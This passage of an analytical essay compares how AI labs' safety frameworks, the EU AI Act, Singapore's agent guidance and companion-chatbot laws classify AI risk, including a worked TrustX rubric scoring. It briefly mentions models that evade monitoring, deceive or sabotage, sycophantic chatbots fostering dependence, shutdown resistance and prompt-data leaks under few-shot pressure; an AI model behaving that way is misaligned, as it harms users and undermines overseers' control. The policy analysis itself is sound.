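Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways, where regulators have intervened. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway. In another incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to Sataua. Waymo said nobody was hurt and then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

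The ban is compatible with the good record on city streets. Three cars making the same kind of mistake in one place suggest a correlated failure, which an average over 270 million miles can obscure. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software changes constantly, so results from earlier versions may not apply to today's cars. He also objects to calling the driving autonomous, because remote staff can help a car that runs into problems. The figures therefore cover the whole deployment, including the remote staff.

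The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy. It shows that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate. To test whether they are safer without supervision than with it, Waymo would need to run the same software on the same routes with and without a trained person ready to take over. The result isn't obvious, since IIHS warns that drivers can lose focus while supervising a partly automated car because the task is monotonous, and that many trust the technology too much.

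A similar test for software agents would need a count of tasks, a consistent definition of harm, and a record of how closely people supervised each task. It would also need a human baseline, since engineers sometimes delete the wrong data themselves. If engineers working alone destroyed important data in 5 of every 100,000 tasks, unsupervised agents in 2, and agents that needed approval in 1, then the unsupervised agents would be safer than the engineers, but autonomy would still have doubled the agents' rate of harm.

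## How safety frameworks and laws classify AI risk

Companies and governments have to decide which AI systems need the strictest controls before anyone has good data on rates of harm, so they classify systems by features they can assess in advance. Autonomy is usually one of these features, but few current frameworks and laws make it the main one.

### What OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to such harm, if tests can measure it, and if the danger is new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria therefore take reversibility into account but do not include autonomy.

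Autonomy appears in some of the thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

| Tracked area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Helps experts create dangerous new threats, or completes the process with tools and no human intervention |
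| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, or makes progress about five times as fast as in 2024 |

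OpenAI used to track "model autonomy" as a separate category. In April 2025 it kept self-improvement as a tracked category but moved long-range autonomy to a list of topics for further research, because it thought the ways this could cause harm were not yet understood well enough. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction, so the ability to work unattended for a long time does not qualify on its own.

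OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats misuse and misalignment separately. OpenAI could argue that a misaligned model is safe to deploy by showing that the model can't complete dangerous tasks autonomously, or that it lacks the permissions and persistence to carry them out. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

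In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It isolated risky work from the internet, reduced standing privileges and expanded monitoring. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI had classified the danger by capability, but it responded mostly by limiting affordances and persistence and by watching the models more closely. It also said that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

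In September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access" and without a person guiding each step. The classification therefore depends on the combination of the model's capability, its tools and access, and its autonomy.

### Two decisions about persuasion

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the same 2025 revision. It said that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for severe harm and that many of the risks needed systemic or societal solutions. It continued to prohibit using its products for political campaigning and to investigate influence operations.

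Persuasion is measurable, as the experiments with tens of thousands of people show. It is harder to show that it meets the criteria of severity and speed, since changes of opinion usually fade and the damage may consist of many separate bad decisions. But a framework designed around sudden disasters can miss harm that is large in total and spread across many cases. For example, the definition of systemic risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths in a single incident, which might not cover 120 suicides in different cities.

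Google DeepMind (2025) made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. The level covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) still described the level as exploratory in March 2026.

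Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) classifies harmful manipulation as misuse, as it does help with weapons and cyberattacks. Google defines misuse as threat actors using a model to cause harm. A campaign that used Gemini to deceive voters could fit this definition, but a chatbot that encouraged a man to stop speaking to his sister would not, because nobody was trying to harm him. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update would not fit either, for the same reason.

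Google considers capabilities, propensities and affordances when it looks for risks, but it defines its thresholds by capability alone. The April revision added lower thresholds for weapons and misalignment, but not for manipulation, to trigger assessments earlier. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the revision as an improvement but criticizes the framework for relying on the company's own judgment.

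In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how it complies with California and EU law. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks but has risk tiers only for the other three. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better response to manipulation than testing beforehand. This is plausible for influence operations, which may involve many accounts posting similar messages. It is less convincing for sycophancy, which OpenAI could have tested for before releasing the GPT-4o update.

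The same document grades loss of control partly by autonomy. A model in the highest tier can work alone for sustained periods, outperform the best human experts on most complex projects, and hide its behavior so well that monitoring can't reliably detect it. A model that did equally long and difficult work but couldn't evade monitoring would not fit this description.

### Anthropic's thresholds for autonomous research

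In 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's scaling policy set one threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company, and a higher one at the ability to dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic worried that AI might improve faster than people could assess the risks and prepare safeguards. Both thresholds were based on what a model could do without help, so a model could reach them even if Anthropic required a person to approve every step.

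Version 3.0, released in February (Anthropic, 2026), broadened the research threshold to include other fields where sudden progress could threaten international security. It also described a danger of sabotage by systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals autonomously and deceive people. This description is closer to a profile than a single scale because it combines affordances and dependence with autonomy and agency.

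Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provisions for external review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* judged that admitting constraints was better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow. It also counted 11 other companies with similar frameworks. Frequent revisions let companies learn from new evidence, but they make it harder for outsiders to hold a company to a threshold it set a year earlier.

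### Help with biological weapons

Biological weapons are the clearest example of how these frameworks don't rank danger by autonomy. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all track the risk that a chatbot could help someone make such a weapon, even though a person would have to do the laboratory work and carry out the attack. Human review offers no protection if the person reading the chatbot's advice is the attacker, and the harm could be enormous and largely impossible to repair.

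Whether chatbots help novices is harder to establish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), from the research organization Active Site, reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks.

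This is reassuring about the average novice using mid-2025 models. But only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect in either direction. Models have also improved a lot since then. Even an effect too small for any trial to detect could matter. If an attack would kill a million people, raising the chance that one attempt succeeds from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would add 100 expected deaths.

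OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. This caution seems justified given how large the harm could be, though it may deny legitimate researchers useful answers. It also means that a chat-only model can face stricter controls than an agent that sorts invoices all day.

### The EU's many criteria

The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to operate with some degree of autonomy, but it classifies most applications by their use rather than their autonomy. Software that ranks job applicants can count as high-risk even if it only writes recommendations for a manager. The Act also bans certain manipulative or deceptive techniques that have the aim or effect of distorting people's behavior and that cause significant harm. Because the effect is enough, the ban may apply in some cases where no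 malicious user is involved.

The Act has a separate test for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's autonomy, the tools it can access, and how many people and businesses use it. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) describes the scheme as inclusive because any one of several conditions can be enough.

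The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, divides the sources of systemic risk into capabilities, propensities, and affordances together with other features of the deployment. It covers autonomy twice, as a capability and as the level of human oversight, because a model may be able to work alone without being allowed to. It also lists access to tools and the number of users. Elsewhere, the Code mentions that harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse can contribute to a systemic risk.

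The Code therefore covers most of the rival axes, but it gives no formula for combining them. A company has to judge for itself whether a widely used chatbot without tools is riskier than a coding agent with a few thousand customers.

### Singapore's framework for agents

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) argues that the major AI regulations predate the widespread deployment of agents. In January 2026, Singapore published voluntary guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

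It separates the factors that affect the severity of a failure from those that affect its likelihood. Severity depends on the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether its actions can be reversed, among other factors. Autonomy and task complexity mainly affect likelihood. For example, lowering the spending limit of an agent that pays invoices reduces the severity of an error, while making it ask for approval reduces the chance that an error gets through.

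The guidance advises organizations to first limit an agent's tools and permissions, then require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions. It also warns that reviewers may trust a reliable agent too much. The advice fits the evidence on agents well, but the framework isn't meant to address a chatbot that makes a lonely user more dependent on it.

### Laws about relationships

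California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. It exempts bots that companies use only for customer service. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts, and must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. If an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break.

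New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, has a more specific definition. It covers systems that remember earlier interactions to personalize a conversation, ask emotional questions without being prompted, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. This memory is a form of persistence, and asking unprompted questions involves a little initiative, but none of this requires tools or the ability to act outside the conversation.

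Draft rules issued by China's internet regulator in December 2025 would require a humanlike AI service to undergo a security assessment once it had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

These laws address harms that a ranking by autonomy would miss, but their remedies may be weak. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, labeling a reply as AI-generated did little to reduce the effects of sycophancy. A reminder every three hours also comes late for someone who has just asked about suicide, so the rules on crisis procedures probably matter more. It may also be unclear which products the laws cover, because people can form relationships with general-purpose assistants not sold as companions.

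Lists of AI risks have long included dependence. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, and its categories include overreliance and the loss of human agency. It also classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. About 21% of the coded risks didn't fit under either a human or an AI cause, because the sources were ambiguous or attributed the risk to interactions between the two. For example, a user might slowly become dependent on a chatbot that agrees with him.

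### One scale or several?

A single scale is easy to understand, but it can put very different systems at the same level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore describe agents by four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy, which is similar to affordances, is how much a system can affect its environment. A Waymo car has high autonomy and acts in the physical world but can only drive, while a general chatbot has much less autonomy and efficacy but can help with far more kinds of tasks. The four dimensions capture these differences but leave out reversibility, persistence and scale of deployment.

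Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose assigning each AI system a tier that would determine who may use it. They grade systems on several axes, which cover capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in the system's field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest tier on any axis applies to the whole system. Their autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or modify its own deployment. They say autonomy multiplies the consequences of misuse or malfunction, so levels 3 and 4 push a system toward the top tier. But a chatbot at level 0 could also be in the top tier if it had dangerous capabilities, and Toh and Jain count persuasion as one.

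### A chatbot and a coding agent on the TrustX rubric

The TrustX rubric by Liu and colleagues is more detailed, giving a system 1, 2 or 3 points on each of twelve dimensions. Suppose we use it to score two systems. The first is a companion chatbot with long-term memory, no tools and a large public following. The second is a small company's coding agent, which has access to live customer data and can run commands on an outside hosting service. An engineer can interrupt the agent, and the company keeps backups that the agent can't delete.

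| Dimension | Companion chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 |
| Scope of decisions | 1 | 1 |
| Chains of actions | 1 | 2 |
| Authority to act | 1 | 3 |
| Reach into other systems | 1 | 3 |
| Number of people affected | 3 | 3 |
| Persistence | 3 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 |
| Control over other agents | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity of data | 2 | 2 |
| Risk from combining information | 3 | 1 |
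| Ways for data to leave | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **19** | **25** |

Both systems are in the high-risk tier because each has at least one score of 3. The individual scores are more useful than the tier because they suggest that the company should restrict the agent's permissions and network access, and that the chatbot's developer should look at what the chatbot remembers.

The chatbot's reversibility score seems too favorable, however, because the rubric covers only a system's actions, and the chatbot takes none. Counting the effects on its users might raise the score to 3. The rubric also has no dimension for sycophancy, persuasion or emotional dependence. The chatbot is in the top tier because of its memory and public reach, so a companion that encouraged delusions would get the same scores as one that handled them well.

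Liu and colleagues' examples show how much a system's score depends on who assigns it. They give 14 points to both a typical question-answering assistant and a coding tool that only suggests code, and 28 to a typical autonomous agent. But they give an agent that carries out purchases and payments the lowest score for authority to act, which in the rubric means a system that only reads or advises. If they had given it a 3 for being able to execute transactions, it would have moved from the medium to the high tier. They describe their scores as illustrative and acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

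### Has anyone checked the weights?

Liu and colleagues don't report comparing their scores with later harm. Their rule for assigning tiers also makes the average score irrelevant, because a system's highest score determines its tier. A system is low-risk only if it scores 1 on everything. A single 2 makes it at least medium-risk, and a single 3 makes it high-risk. Of the 3<sup>12</sup> = 531,441 possible sets of scores, one is low-risk, 4,095 are medium-risk and 527,345, or about 99%, are high-risk. Real systems aren't spread evenly across these possibilities, but a company with fifty agents might find that nearly all of them need the strictest controls.

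Using the highest score can still make sense. Galdon Clavell and colleagues show why with earlier tests of whether a version of GPT-4 would reveal email addresses from its prompt. It revealed none when simply asked, 51% after one example of such a disclosure, and 84% after three. They grade the model on the worst result because the average of 45% would hide how quickly its protection failed. This grade is at least based on a measurement, but the cutoffs that turn leak rates into grades are a first attempt, and the test doesn't measure how many people the leaks would harm.

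To check a rubric properly, researchers could score 1,000 deployments at launch, follow them for a year, and record their use and the harm they caused. They could then test whether the full profile predicted harm better than autonomy alone. This might work for common harms such as lost files or mistaken payments, but it would work poorly for catastrophes. If none occurred that year, researchers would learn little about which system was closest to causing one.

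### Profiles as legal thresholds

A company needs to know in advance whether a law applies to it, and a long profile makes that difficult. If two assessors agreed on each dimension 90% of the time, independently of the others, they would agree on all twelve only 0.9<sup>12</sup> ≈ 28% of the time. Many disagreements wouldn't change the tier, but under the TrustX rule a single disputed 3 could. A company would also have a strong incentive to argue that each borderline score should be a 2.

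Simple thresholds avoid many of these disputes, but they can be poor measures of danger. It is fairly easy to verify whether a model was trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but that number doesn't show whether the model answers homework questions or controls a bank's payments. A threshold based on the number of users would miss a dangerous model used only inside a company, and one based on autonomy would miss a model that helps people make weapons but doesn't act on its own.

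A law could use simple triggers to decide which systems need an assessment, such as reaching a certain number of users, being able to make payments without approval, or giving meaningful help with weapons. The resulting profile would then determine what the company had to do, such as limit permissions, keep backups or test for sycophancy. The EU already does something like this for general-purpose models, with a computing-power threshold followed by a broader risk assessment. Toh and Jain recommend that independent bodies define the tiers, which would give companies less opportunity to choose favorable scores. Regulators would also have to reassess systems after launch, because a companion app can go from a thousand users to a million without a change to its model.
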